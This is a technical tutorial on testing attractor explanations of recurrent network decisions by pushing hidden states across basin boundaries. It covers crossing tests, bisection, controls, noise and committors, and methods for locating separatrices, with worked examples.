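# Testing attractor explanations of neural networks by pushing hidden states across basin boundaries

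## What does an attractor explanation of a decision claim?

A recurrent neural network computes in repeated steps and carries an internal state from each step to the next. According to an attractor explanation, the network reaches a decision when this state settles into one of several stable resting states, each of which stands for one decision. Under this explanation, a boundary in the space of possible states separates the starting points that lead to different resting states. Pushing the state across the boundary should therefore change the decision, while a push that stops just short of it should not. A crossing test compares predicted with observed changes over many such pushes.

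### States that settle

The hidden state, written h, is the full list of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next, including the contents of any memory cells. With u for the input, one step of the network is

h(t+1) = F(h(t), u)

where training has fixed the rule F. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, treat recurrent networks in just this way, as a map applied over and over, which opens them to the mathematics of dynamical systems.

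The simplest kind of attractor requires an update rule that stays the same from step to step. When the input varies, the rule varies with it, and the basin boundary can move too. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) gives an example in which the input keeps switching the system between two update rules and the boundary shifts over time. Analysts therefore usually hold the input u at one value, very often zero, and let the network run until the state stops changing. Any claim about where the resting states lie then applies to the network under that input.

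A single number, x, is enough for a system with two decisions in it. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, start from this one:

dx/dt = x − x³

Here x changes continuously, but a computer would run the equation as a repeated update, such as x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1·(x(t) − x(t)³), so it is the same sort of system as the network above. The rate of change is zero at −1, 0 and +1. At x = 0.5 it is 0.375, so x grows, and at x = 1.5 it is −1.875, so x shrinks. Every positive starting value ends at +1 and, by symmetry, every negative one ends at −1.

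Those two end points are attractors, meaning that the system moves towards them from nearby states and then stays there. An attractor can also be a set of states, such as a cycle that the system repeats forever. The basin of attraction of +1 is the set of states from which the system ends up at +1, here all positive numbers. The separatrix, or basin boundary, is the border between two basins, here the single point 0. A state exactly at 0 stays there, but the slightest nudge sends it away. Decisions take longer when they start near the boundary. The state needs about 1.3 units of time to reach 0.9 from 0.5, and about 5.3 from 0.01.

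With two or more numbers in the state, the boundary becomes a curve or a surface. Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, worked through a two-dimensional case in 2013:

dx/dt = (1 − x²)·y

dy/dt = x/2 − y

The attractors lie at (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2). The third resting state, at (0, 0), is a saddle, which attracts states along one direction and repels them along another. The states that flow into a saddle make up its stable manifold. In this system the separatrix is the saddle's stable manifold, a curve through (0, 0).

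The same construction works in high dimensions. Hirsch, Wu and Chiang (1988), in *Stability regions of nonlinear autonomous dynamical systems*, proved for a large class of systems that the boundary of a basin consists of the stable manifolds of the resting states and closed orbits that lie on it. If the system has at least two stable resting states and n numbers in its state, the boundary has n − 1 dimensions. The theorem requires that no resting state or closed orbit on the boundary has a neutral direction, neither attracting nor repelling, except the direction along the orbit itself. It also requires that stable and unstable manifolds cross cleanly where they meet, and that every path on the boundary approaches one of those states or orbits. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calculating Domain of Attraction Boundary of Power Systems*, give a corrected version, since later mathematicians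 found a flaw in a lemma and had to strengthen the assumptions. They also explain that saddles and closed orbits with a single unstable direction matter most, because the stable manifolds of the others have too few dimensions to fill any area of the boundary.

That theorem concerns systems that change continuously in time. Eisenmann and colleagues point out that in a network that updates in discrete steps, a saddle's stable manifold may consist of disconnected pieces if F has no unique inverse.

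### The flip-flop task

The one-bit flip-flop is the standard example of a two-attractor decision in a trained network. The network receives brief positive or negative pulses at random times, with no input in between. Its output must hold the sign of the latest pulse until a pulse of the opposite sign arrives. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes this requirement as a "bistable memory", with stable fixed points on either side of a nonlinear boundary.

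During the gaps the input is the same whichever answer is correct, so the hidden state has to store the answer. Two attractors under zero input, one for each answer, do this. A pulse that repeats the current sign leaves the state in its basin, and a pulse of the opposite sign pushes it across the separatrix, after which it relaxes to the other attractor. The task is useful partly because the experimenter knows the correct answer at every moment. Dabholkar and Barak trained a two-unit network on it, small enough that its whole state space can be drawn, and a 64-unit network whose boundary has too many dimensions to draw. A two-bit version of the task needs four memories, and a three-bit version needs eight.

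### Finding the fixed points

A trained network's attractors come from training rather than design, so researchers have to search for them. They can find them by running the network forwards. Running it backwards, where that is possible, leads to repellers, which push states away in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, because a state reaches a saddle only if it starts exactly on the saddle's stable manifold.

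Sussillo and Barak turned the search into a minimisation. They wrote it for continuous time; for a step-by-step network the quantity to minimise is

q(h) = ½·|F(h, u) − h|²

which is half the squared length of the step that the network takes from h. It is zero exactly at the fixed points, the states that the update leaves unchanged, whether they are stable or not. The analyst picks many states that the network visits in normal operation and lets an optimiser slide each one downhill on q. Some searches end at a slow point, where q is small without reaching zero and the state lingers. Slow points matter too, in Sussillo and Barak's view, because few realistic tasks require a memory that lasts for ever.

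The next step is to linearise F, which means replacing it near each point with its best linear approximation. The eigenvalues of that approximation show whether small deviations shrink or grow in each direction. The point is an attractor if they shrink in every direction, and a saddle if they shrink in some and grow in others.

Sussillo and Barak tried this on a 1,000-unit network trained on the three-bit flip-flop. From 600 starting states, the search returned 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Two had four unstable directions each, and Sussillo and Barak saw "no obvious utility" in them. The other 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, which mediated the transitions between memories. To check that the network used these saddles, they took one transition and increased the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. The network's path came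 closer to the saddle with each increase, until the state crossed to the new memory. This experiment is a precursor of the crossing test, but it varied the input rather than the hidden state, and they reported no predicted threshold to compare with the observed one.

They searched the flip-flop network for fixed points with its input switched off. A second network produced sine waves at 51 different frequencies. They searched it with the constant input that specified the frequency left on, and the fixed points they found did not exist without that input.

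*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) applied the method to networks that judge whether a review is favourable. *JEDI* (2026) still uses a version of it, including on recordings from motor cortex.

### What the fixed points leave out

A saddle is one point on the separatrix, a boundary that may have hundreds of dimensions. Everywhere else on the separatrix the state is moving, sometimes quickly, and q does not distinguish these points from points off the boundary. Dabholkar and Barak write that the speed of the state "does not reveal the full separatrix".

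The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies linearising only in a neighbourhood of the fixed point, as *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) notes, and the size of that neighbourhood isn't known in advance. Outside it, linearising can predict the wrong attractor even in the two-dimensional system above, where the saddle's position is known exactly. Close to the saddle, the separatrix runs along the line y = −1.37x. At x = −0.9, that line puts the boundary at y = 1.23, but the equations put it at about 1.93. A state at (−0.9, 1.5) lies between the two, so the linear approximation predicts that it goes to the attractor at (1, 1/2), when it actually goes to (−1, −1/2).

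A separatrix may also contain no fixed points. Dabholkar and Barak built a system that circles at a constant rate while its radius drifts towards either 1 or 3. The boundary is the circle of radius 2, and a search for fixed points on it finds none because the state never stops moving. Other methods trace the whole boundary, some by training a classifier to distinguish the basins, as in *Generative Learning of Separatrices* (2026).

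### What the explanation predicts

A full attractor explanation of a decision is a landscape map, a statement of where the attractors, basins and separatrices lie under a given input. The map assigns a decision to every state it covers, including states the network never visits on its own.

An attractor explanation can be tested by adding a vector d, called a displacement, to a hidden state h once and then letting the network run on unaided. The final decision should change, or flip, if h and h + d lie in different basins on the map, and stay the same if they lie in the same basin. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, made the same point about power grids and rainforests, writing that complete knowledge of a basin would sort disturbances into "the permissible and the impermissible".

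The map also predicts the crossing size in a given direction, which is how far the state must be pushed before the outcome changes. For dx/dt = x − x³ with the state at +1, the crossing size is 1 in the negative direction. There is no crossing size in the positive direction, so even a push from 1 to 5 does not change the outcome.

With more dimensions, the best direction to push is harder to guess, even when the attractors' locations are known. Dabholkar and Barak show this in a three-unit network trained on the two-bit flip-flop. A push aimed straight at the desired attractor failed to get there, but a push of the same length from the same starting state succeeded when it was aimed using knowledge of the separatrix.

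That result matters for a much more common kind of evidence. Researchers often record many hidden states, project them onto the two or three directions in which they vary most (the principal components), and find one cluster of states for each decision. For example, *Exploring Flip Flop memories and beyond* (2020) reports that in several networks trained on the three-bit task, the eight memory states sit at the corners of a cube, rotated differently in each network. The cube shows where the states gather, but not where a state halfway along an edge would go.

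A small change to the one-dimensional system shows that the attractors' locations don't determine where the boundary is. In dx/dt = (x − 0.6)(1 − x²), the attractors are still −1 and +1, so a plot of settled states would show the same two clusters as before. But the separatrix has moved from 0 to 0.6, and the crossing size for a state at +1 has dropped from 1 to 0.4. An analyst who guessed that the boundary was midway between the clusters would wrongly place it at 0.

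Projections also discard directions. In Sussillo and Barak's network, the input pulses acted along directions outside the first three principal components, so a plot of those components showed the eight memories clearly but left those directions out.

Clusters do not even establish that the states are attractors. If the input wrote either −1 or +1 into a store that keeps whatever value it holds, so that dx/dt = 0, the plot would again show two clusters. After a push from +1 to 0.5, the original system returns to +1, the one with the shifted boundary goes to −1, and the passive store stays at 0.5.

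## How is a crossing test carried out?

A crossing test needs a landscape map and a network that the analyst can stop, alter and restart. The procedure has these steps:

1. Hold the input at the value to which the map applies.
2. Run the network as usual, stop it and copy its hidden state h. This copy is the base state.
3. Choose a direction, a vector v of length 1.
4. Work out the predicted crossing size from the map. It is the smallest length L at which h + L·v lies in a different basin from h.
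5. Replace h with h + L·v for some length L.
6. Let the network run on until it settles.
7. Record the decision.
8. Go back to h and repeat steps 5 to 7 with other lengths to find the observed crossing size.
9. Repeat the whole procedure from many base states and in many directions.

The prediction has to come before the runs, because otherwise the analyst could adjust the map to fit them.

Some tasks need an input that changes during the trial. *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) describes networks trained on a task with a left or right cue, a delay, and then a "go" cue to respond. Qian and Pehlevan pushed the state during the delay and let the trial continue through the go cue. In such a test, the displaced and undisturbed runs must receive the same sequence of inputs, and a map would also have to cover the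 change of input.

### A worked example

A system with two numbers in its state is small enough to check by hand:

dx/dt = x + 4y − (x + 2y)³

dy/dt = −y

Let the decision be the sign of x once the system has settled. The combination s = x + 2y has an equation of its own. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives

ds/dt = x + 4y − s³ − 2y = s − s³

which is the one-variable system from the previous section. So s goes to +1 or −1 depending on its starting sign, while y shrinks to zero. The attractors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the separatrix is the line x + 2y = 0, which passes through a saddle at (0, 0).

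If the base state is (1, 0), a push of length L straight at the other attractor leads to (1 − L, 0), where s = 1 − L, so the predicted crossing size is 1. A push of length L at right angles to the boundary, in the direction −(1, 2)/√5, lowers s by √5·L. Its predicted crossing size is 1/√5, or about 0.447, the smallest for any direction. Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025), in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*, call this smallest push the attractor's "minimal critical shock".

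The table gives the result of four pushes from (1, 0), all of length 0.6.

| Direction of the push | State after the push | s after the push | Predicted crossing size | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at (−1, 0) | (0.40, 0) | 0.40 | 1 | unchanged |
| At right angles to the boundary, towards it | (0.73, −0.54) | −0.34 | 0.447 | flips |
| At right angles to the boundary, away from it | (1.27, 0.54) | 2.34 | none | unchanged |
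| Parallel to the boundary | (1.54, −0.27) | 1.00 | none | unchanged |

The push aimed at the other attractor leaves the state closer to it (1.4 away) than the push that flips the decision does (1.8 away), so distance to an attractor is a poor guide to which basin a state is in.

Reading the output straight after the push would also mislead. In the run that flips, x starts at 0.73 and stays positive for 0.64 units of time before it heads for −1. The opposite error is possible after a push to (−0.5, 0.5), which makes x negative at once. Because s is 0.5, the state returns to (1, 0), and x is positive again after about 0.42 units.

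### Choosing base states and directions

Crossing size depends on the base state, even among states that give the same output. Suppose an earlier input has left y at a nonzero value. The shortest crossing from (1, 0.3) is 0.716, four times the 0.179 needed from (1, −0.3), although x = 1 in both states.

Eisenmann and colleagues found such a difference in a network trained to model a cell that can either rest or oscillate. The network's state had 25 numbers. The shortest distance to the boundary was about 1.2 from the resting state and about 2.3 from the lowest point of the oscillation. Testing only resting states would not have shown how much harder the oscillation was to stop.

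Lengths also depend on units. Some networks have memory cells whose values range much more widely than the rest of the state, so a push of length 1 is a smaller relative change in those cells than elsewhere. Morr and colleagues use ordinary Euclidean distance but suggest a weighted version for systems with mixed variables. A crossing test can use either, as long as predicted and observed sizes are measured the same way.

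If the analyst displaces the rest of the state but leaves the memory cells alone, the network may restore the old decision from them. This is still a legitimate displacement, but the prediction has to be for the full state it creates, including the unchanged memory cells. Chemists face the same difficulty with molecules. *What Rate Theories Compute* (2026) explains that the outcome of a reaction generally depends on the atoms' momentum as well as their position.

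As for directions, an obvious choice is the one with the smallest predicted crossing size. Dabholkar and Barak look for it with a map in the form of a function ψ that is zero on the separatrix. Starting from random points around the base state h, an optimiser searches for a state z that makes

|ψ(z)| + γ·|z − h|²

as small as possible. The first term draws z to the boundary and the second keeps it close to h, with γ setting the balance between them.

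Pushing the state only in the direction from one attractor to the other is a weak test, although it requires no map of the basins. In the worked example, an analyst who wrongly placed the boundary at x = 0, midway between the attractors, would correctly predict a crossing size of 1 in that direction. At right angles to the true boundary, the same wrong map predicts a crossing size of 2.236, five times the 0.447 at which the network actually flips, so only this second direction reveals the error.

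Dabholkar and Barak test their 64-unit network in many directions. They draw random cubic curves from one attractor to the other, bending through all 64 dimensions. Each curve must cross the separatrix somewhere. They run the network from 100 points along the curve to find where the outcome changes, and compare that position with the point where ψ is zero. Every point on the curve is a displacement from the starting attractor, but the direction and length of the displacement change together along the curve.

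Because the random curves bend away from the straight line between the attractors, they also test the map where it had less training data. To build the map, Dabholkar and Barak first simulate states along that line, find where it crosses the boundary, and train ψ on samples around that point. Success on the straight line would therefore partly reflect information used to build the map.

### Finding the observed crossing size

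Running 100 points per curve is thorough but slow. *Separatrix Locator*, a UniReps blog post on the same method, describes a binary search along each curve for a 668-unit network. The search starts with one push that doesn't change the decision and a longer one that does. It then repeatedly tries the length halfway between them and keeps the half that contains the change.

In the worked example, the analyst could push the hidden state at right angles to the boundary, starting with a range of 0 to 0.6 for the crossing size and testing the midpoint of the remaining range on each run. A push of 0.3 fails to cross the boundary, 0.45 crosses it, and 0.375 fails. After seven runs, the crossing size must lie between 0.4453 and 0.45, and three more runs would narrow this range eightfold.

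Bisection assumes that the outcome changes only once within the range. If the boundary curves, a longer push can pass through the new basin and out the other side, and bisection will find one crossing and miss the rest. A coarse scan beforehand shows whether this happens.

If the boundary is fractal, the outcome keeps changing at every scale, and bisection still returns a number but can return a different one when the starting range changes slightly. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016) studied a driven pendulum with such a boundary in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*. They ran the same 50 starting states at several levels of numerical precision, and some ended at different attractors depending on the precision.

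The same work describes how to recognise the problem. Suppose the analyst knows each starting state only to within an error ε, and measures the fraction of states whose outcome is therefore uncertain. This fraction is proportional to ε if the boundary is smooth, but to ε raised to some power below 1 if it is fractal. If that power were 0.1, halving the fraction would require reducing ε about a thousandfold instead of halving it.

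### Why close calls take longer

The worked example shows how much longer a decision takes near the boundary. Dabholkar and Barak use the quantity

φ = s/√(1 − s²)

which is zero on the boundary and grows without limit as s approaches either attractor. Differentiating it and substituting ds/dt = s − s³ gives

dφ/dt = (s − s³)/(1 − s²)^(3/2) = s/√(1 − s²) = φ

so φ grows as e^t, whatever its starting value. To reach s = 0.5, φ must reach 0.577. Starting from s = 0.4 this takes about 0.3 units of time, and starting from s = 0.001 it takes about 6.4. Near the boundary φ is almost equal to s, so every tenfold reduction in distance adds ln 10, or 2.3 units, to the wait.

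In other systems, the time to converge usually grows in the same logarithmic way as the starting state gets closer to the boundary, at a rate that depends on how fast the saddle repels. If a network's saddle multiplies small deviations by 1.05 at each step, starting ten times closer to the boundary adds about 47 steps. Morr and colleagues note that in many smooth systems the time to converge goes to infinity at the boundary.

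Bisection is designed to converge on these slow cases. In the example above, the push of 0.3 leaves s at 0.33, and s passes 0.5 after half a unit of time. The push of 0.45 leaves s at −0.006, and s takes 4.5 units to reach −0.5.

If every run stops at a fixed time, some of the closest runs will therefore be undecided, and the result depends on how they are scored. Qian and Pehlevan average the output over the last 50 steps and count a flip only if this average is within a quarter of the gap between the two targets from the target for the opposite choice. A run that ends halfway counts as no flip. This is a reasonable way to avoid false flips, but it overestimates crossing sizes if the runs are too short. In the worked example, with runs of 3 units, the rule would require s to be below −0.5 at the end, and bisection would settle on 0.460 when the true value is 0.447.

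A better procedure continues each run until it reaches a target region or a cut-off time, and records when it arrives, as *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) does. The analyst can then classify runs that reach the cut-off separately, and can double the cut-off to check whether any outcomes change.

The target region should lie around an attractor. Slow movement alone doesn't show that the state has reached one, because states also move slowly near a saddle. In the worked example, the speed at s = 0.001 and y = 0 is only 0.001, although the decision has barely begun. Schultz and colleagues define a basin in practice as the set of states that enter a trapping region and stay there. Using this definition also makes it possible to detect runs that settle somewhere the map does not list, whereas a rule based only on the sign of the output would assign them to one decision or the other.

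Waiting longer helps only up to a point. Schultz and colleagues warn that when a run stays near the boundary, numerical errors can push it to the wrong side. In single precision, the rounding error on a number near 1 is roughly 10⁻⁷, and a state that close to the boundary in the worked example takes about 16 units of time to move clearly to one side. If a run is still near the boundary after that, rounding determines its outcome. Schultz and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation in single and double precision and comparing the difference between the results with the sampling error.

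Step size can cause errors too, if the system is really continuous in time. If a computer runs the worked example in steps of 0.1, a push away from the boundary that raises s above √11 (about 3.32) makes the next update overshoot zero, and the state ends up at −1. Under the differential equation, the state would never cross zero. For a network that updates in discrete steps, the overshoot would be real behaviour, and a map derived from a continuous approximation would miss it.

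The slowing is also a testable prediction. If the decision flips because the state has crossed a separatrix of this kind, a plot of settling time against push length should peak sharply at the crossing size. In a passive store with a threshold on its output, the decision would flip just as abruptly, but without any slowing.

### Controls

A push that flips the decision where the map predicts may have crossed the predicted boundary, or it may just have been large enough to disrupt the network. The most direct control is a push of the same length from the same base state, in a direction that the map predicts will not cross the boundary. In the worked example, this is the push parallel to the boundary, which moves the state by 0.6 and leaves s at exactly 1. If it flipped the decision as often as the push towards the boundary, the length of the push would be the better explanation.

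Random directions are a more common control, but a weaker one in a large network. A random unit vector in n dimensions typically has a component of only about 1/√n perpendicular to any given surface. If the boundary is roughly flat, half of all random directions lead away from it and never cross, and a push in one of the others must typically be about √n times as long as the shortest crossing push. This factor is 8 for 64 units and about 26 for 668. Random pushes of the same length as the shortest crossing push will therefore hardly ever flip the decision. This result shows that the network generally withstands pushes of that size, but almost any map would predict it.

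The analyst should also push along both v and −v. In the worked example, there is a boundary on only one side of (1, 0), so only one of the two pushes can flip the decision. From (−1, 0), only the opposite push can flip it. A push that disrupts the network at random would not produce this pattern.

Finally, the analyst needs the flip rate with no push. In a network without noise this is zero, since the same state under the same input always leads to the same outcome. With noise it can be large. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed a language model's output back to it for 30 steps and injected text partway through. When the loop kept adding to a transcript, pairs of runs with no injection ended in different clusters about 35% of the time because the model samples its words at random. With injected text the rate levelled off near 67%, so at most about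 32 percentage points were due to the injection. Some runs left their starting cluster and then came back, so Kaplanski also separately counts the runs that were still outside it at the end.

An analyst who controls the noise can make a cleaner comparison. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) starts altered and unaltered runs of a network from the same state and gives them identical random inputs, so any difference between the runs comes from the alteration. In the same experiments, the network kept switching between clusters after interventions on neurons outside the groups thought to drive the switching. The comparison needs repeating with other noise sequences, because one sequence is only one sample.

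### Scoring the result

The simplest score is agreement, the share of displacements for which the map correctly predicts whether the decision flips. A wrong map can score highly if most of the pushes are too short to reach the true boundary. For example, we could test the wrong map, which places the boundary at x = 0, from (1, 0) with 900 pushes of length 0.4 and 100 of length 0.6, all in random directions. The map predicts no flips. It is right about all 900 shorter pushes, which can't reach the true boundary, but about 23 of the longer ones do flip the decision. The map misses all of these flips and still agrees with the network on nearly 98% of displacements.

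Very long pushes can also be easy to predict, if they go far past every plausible boundary. The test should therefore use lengths close to the predicted crossing size, such as 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 times that size. If the map is correct, half of these pushes should flip, so always predicting "no flip" would be right no more than 50% of the time. The wrong map's accuracy also falls to 50% for pushes at right angles to the true boundary, because all four flip and it predicts only two. Pushes are most useful for comparing two maps when the maps predict different outcomes, which in this direction happens at any length between 0.447 and 2.236.

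Agreement also has a sampling error. Schultz and colleagues give the standard formula, √(p(1 − p)/N), for a proportion p estimated from N independent runs. With 100 runs and a true rate of one half, the error is 5 percentage points, however many dimensions the system has. But pushes from the same base state are not independent samples of base states, so 100 pushes from one state give little evidence of how accurate the map is elsewhere.

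Comparing crossing sizes gives a finer score. The ratio of observed to predicted size is usually easier to interpret than the difference, since an error of 0.1 is serious when the crossing size is 0.2 and trivial when it is 5. For the wrong map, the ratio is 1 in the straight direction and 0.2 at right angles to the true boundary. Some directions have no predicted crossing, so a flip there has no ratio. The analyst has to count such flips separately and state the longest push tried.

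A flip rate is harder to interpret without a predicted crossing size to compare it with. Qian and Pehlevan push both ways along each direction, using six sizes, at three times during the delay, in left and right trials. The flip rate is the fraction of these 72 runs per direction that flip. This allows a fair comparison of directions within one experiment. But if the boundary is roughly flat, only one of the two ways can flip a given trial, so even a perfectly aimed direction would have a flip rate of about 50%. The rate also depends on which six sizes they chose.

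### Flips under noise

With noise, two runs from the same displaced state can end at different attractors. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) therefore replaces basin membership with a probability, which the map now has to predict. The analyst has to repeat each push many times to estimate that probability. Plain bisection no longer works, because one unlikely outcome could send the search the wrong way. The observed crossing size becomes the push length at which half of the runs switch attractors.

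The natural plot shows flip probability against signed predicted distance, which is the length of the push minus the predicted crossing size. This distance is negative short of the predicted boundary and positive beyond it. With a perfect map and no noise, flip probability jumps from 0 to 1 at a distance of zero. Noise turns this step into a slope that should pass one half near zero, though the half-way point shifts a little if the pull away from the boundary is stronger on one side than on the other.

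In the worked example, adding white noise of strength 0.1 to the equation for s spreads the step in flip probability over a narrow range of push sizes. For pushes at right angles to the boundary, the probability rises from about 16% at 0.416 to about 84% at 0.479. If the rise had the same shape but reached 50% at 0.6, the boundary would be in the wrong place on the map. A rise much wider than the noise can produce would suggest that the map's errors vary from one base state to another.

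States on the predicted boundary can flip half the time on average even when the map is wrong about every one of them, because half may always flip while the other half never do. Chemists check for this by estimating the committor, the probability that a noisy run reaches one outcome before the other, separately for many states on the proposed boundary. *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow* (2024) explains that the estimates should cluster tightly around 0.5, not just average 0.5. According to *What Rate Theories Compute*, a broad spread means that the proposed coordinate leaves out something that affects the outcome.

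*Computing committors in collective variables via Mahalanobis diffusion maps* (2021) used the test to choose between two methods of locating the boundary. It started 200 runs from each of 1,000 points on the predicted boundary. The estimates peaked at 0.5 for one method and at 0.75 for the other, so the second method's predicted boundary lay too far to one side. The sampling error of each estimate is about 0.035, far too small to explain the gap.

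Sampling error does widen the histogram, so even a perfect map would not put every estimate at exactly 0.5. *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction* (2020) corrects for this by relating the spread of the estimates to the spread of the true probabilities. If μ is the mean, N the number of runs from each state, σ the standard deviation of the true probabilities and σ_H that of the estimates, then

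σ_H² = σ²·(1 − 1/N) + μ(1 − μ)/N

With N = 200, μ = 0.5 and σ_H = 0.05, the true spread σ is about 0.035. With only 10 runs from each state, sampling alone would give σ_H = 0.16, and a true spread of about 0.035 would increase that so little that the analyst could easily miss it.

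## How is the boundary located before the test?

An analyst can find a basin boundary by running the network from many states and noting where the outcome changes, or by calculating it from the update rule F. Running the network gives accurate boundary points, but the crossing test also runs the network and notes the outcome, so the prediction may already include the test's result. Calculation avoids this problem but relies on approximations.

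### Bisection between two basins

The bisection used in the previous section to measure crossing sizes can also locate boundary points for a map. The analyst starts with two states from different basins, which need not be attractors themselves, and repeatedly halves the interval between them. Twenty runs shrink it to about a millionth of its original length. *Edge States in the Climate System* (2016) describes this procedure, with one simulation per midpoint, for a climate model that can settle into a warm state or a frozen "snowball" state.

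These searches take a long time because runs slow down near the boundary. In the previous section's example, where the saddle multiplies small deviations by 1.05 at each step, the slowing adds about 3,000 steps or more over 20 runs. *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation* (2025), which applies bisection to an ocean current that can be on or off, warns that the method requires a lot of computation in complex models, especially when runs converge slowly. The 20 runs locate only one point on the boundary, which has 63 dimensions in a 64-unit network. A grid with only ten points along each dimension would need 10⁶³ points.

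Edge tracking extends bisection by following the boundary. Once bisection has found two close states on opposite sides of the boundary, the analyst runs the network from both. The runs stay close at first, then separate exponentially. When the gap passes a set limit, the analyst bisects again between the two current states and repeats the process. *Basin boundary, edge of chaos, and edge state in a two-dimensional model* (2008) uses a limit of 0.005 for the difference in either variable.

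The worked example from the previous section has the equations dx/dt = x + 4y − (x + 2y)³ and dy/dt = −y, and its boundary is the line where s = x + 2y is zero. Suppose bisection has bracketed the boundary point (2, −1) with two states whose values of s differ by 0.001. After 2.3 units of time, the gap grows to 0.01 and y shrinks to −0.1, so the pair brackets (0.2, −0.1). Another round brings the pair to (0.02, −0.01), and further rounds approach the saddle at (0, 0).

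Researchers call the end point an edge state. It attracts other states that are on the boundary and repels those that are not. In *Localization and bistability of bioconvection in a doubly periodic domain* (2024), a study of the flow patterns that swimming microorganisms create, the edge state is a saddle from which paths lead to both attractors. Edge tracking can therefore find the saddle between a given pair of basins without searching through all the other fixed points.

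### Linearising at a saddle

Suppose that h* is a saddle with one unstable direction, and that J is the matrix of the best linear approximation to F at h*. Close to the saddle,

h(t+1) − h* ≈ J·(h(t) − h*)

Let λ be the eigenvalue of J whose size is above 1, and let w be its left eigenvector, the row vector for which wJ = λw. Multiplying both sides of the equation by w gives

w·(h(t+1) − h*) ≈ λ·w·(h(t) − h*)

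The number c = w·(h − h*) is therefore multiplied by λ at every step, and it keeps its sign if λ is positive. States with positive c leave the saddle on one side, states with negative c leave on the other, and states with c = 0 flow into the saddle. The predicted boundary is the flat surface c = 0. Running the network once from each side shows which attractor each sign leads to. If λ is below −1, the state changes sides at every step, so the sign of c can't be used this way to predict the attractor.

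The crossing size from a base state h0 in the direction v is the length L at which c reaches zero:

w·(h0 + L·v − h*) = 0

L = −w·(h0 − h*)/(w·v)

A negative L means the boundary lies in the opposite direction. If w·v is zero, the push runs parallel to the predicted boundary and never crosses it.

In the worked example, the rows of J at (0, 0) are (1, 4) and (0, −1). In continuous time, a direction is unstable if its eigenvalue is positive, so the unstable eigenvalue is 1. Its left eigenvector is (1, 2), so the predicted boundary is x + 2y = 0. For a push from (1, 0) at right angles to this boundary, the formula gives a crossing size of 1/√5, or about 0.447. Both predictions are exact only because the true boundary in this system is a straight line.

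The left eigenvector w is easy to confuse with the right eigenvector, (1, 0), which is the direction in which states leave the saddle. Using the right eigenvector in place of w would put the boundary at x = 0, as in the incorrect map from the previous section, which made one crossing size five times too large. The two eigenvectors point the same way if J is symmetric, but J is rarely symmetric in a trained recurrent network.

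Linearising takes very little work once the analyst has found a saddle. The flat surface is only an approximation, because the true boundary usually curves away from it, as it did in Sussillo and Barak's two-dimensional system. With more than two attractors, each saddle also has its own surface, and the sign of c at one saddle distinguishes only between the basins that meet there.

### Tracing the boundary backwards

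Away from the saddle, the boundary consists of states that the network will eventually carry into it. An analyst can therefore extend the flat surface by running the network backwards. Eisenmann and colleagues do this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The basic form of the update is

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + W·max(0, h(t)) + b

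where A and W are matrices of weights and b is a constant vector. As long as the same units stay positive, this is a linear rule plus a constant. A network with M such units has 2^M regions, one for each combination of positive and non-positive units, and each region has its own linear rule. In the saddle's own region, linearising F involves no approximation.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Find a saddle, using SCYFI, a search algorithm that exploits the same linear regions.
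2. Compute the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have a size below 1. They span the flat piece of boundary around the saddle.
3. Scatter sample points over this piece and run them backwards into neighbouring regions.
4. Fit a surface to the points in each new region. Principal component analysis gives a flat piece. Where the region's rule makes states spiral, a variant of it, kernel PCA, fits a curved one.
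5. Repeat from the new pieces until no new regions turn up, or until the number of repetitions reaches a set limit.

If a piece is flat, with a vector n perpendicular to it and a point p on it, the earlier formula gives the crossing size, with n in place of w and p in place of h*. The crossing counts only if h0 + L·v lies in the piece's region.

To run a step backwards, the analyst has to invert the rule of the region that the previous state was in, without knowing which region that was. The algorithm first assumes that the previous state was in the same region as the current one, computes a candidate for it and runs the candidate forwards to check that it reaches the current state. If the check fails, the algorithm tries the region in which the candidate lies, then regions that worked for earlier steps, and then other combinations of positive and non-positive units.

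There may also be more than one previous state. Suppose a one-variable update multiplies negative numbers by 0.5 and positive numbers by −0.5. Both −1 and 1 then lead to −0.5, so the step has no unique inverse. The inverse is unique only if the determinants of the matrices in neighbouring regions have the same sign. Eisenmann and colleagues encourage this during training with a penalty proportional to the average of max(0, −det J) over a sample of regions, where J is a region's matrix. Sampling only 1% of the regions, chosen from those the network passed through, made the update almost fully invertible. The penalty does not help with a network that is already trained, because retraining it would produce a different network.

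In high dimensions nobody can check the result by looking at it, so Eisenmann and colleagues use a quality score. It relies on the fact that states on the true boundary flow into the saddle. For each sampled state h they calculate

δ(h) = the smallest value, over all steps k, of |F^k(h) − h*|²/|h − h*|²

where F^k(h) is the state after k steps. This is close to 0 if the run from h reaches the saddle and 1 if the run never gets any closer to it. The score is the share of randomly chosen states whose δ is larger than any δ on the traced boundary, minus the median δ on that boundary. For a network trained on the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of atmospheric convection, the share was 0.90 and the median was 0.12, so the score was 0.78. Scores for their four trained networks ranged from 0.76 to 0.97.

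A correctly traced boundary can still get a low score. Tiny numerical errors grow along the unstable direction, so a run that should end at the saddle can miss it, especially if the approach takes many steps. If the search misses a saddle, the traced boundary will lack the part that belongs to that saddle but can still get a high score. The method also fails on fractal boundaries, which flat or gently curved pieces cannot reproduce.

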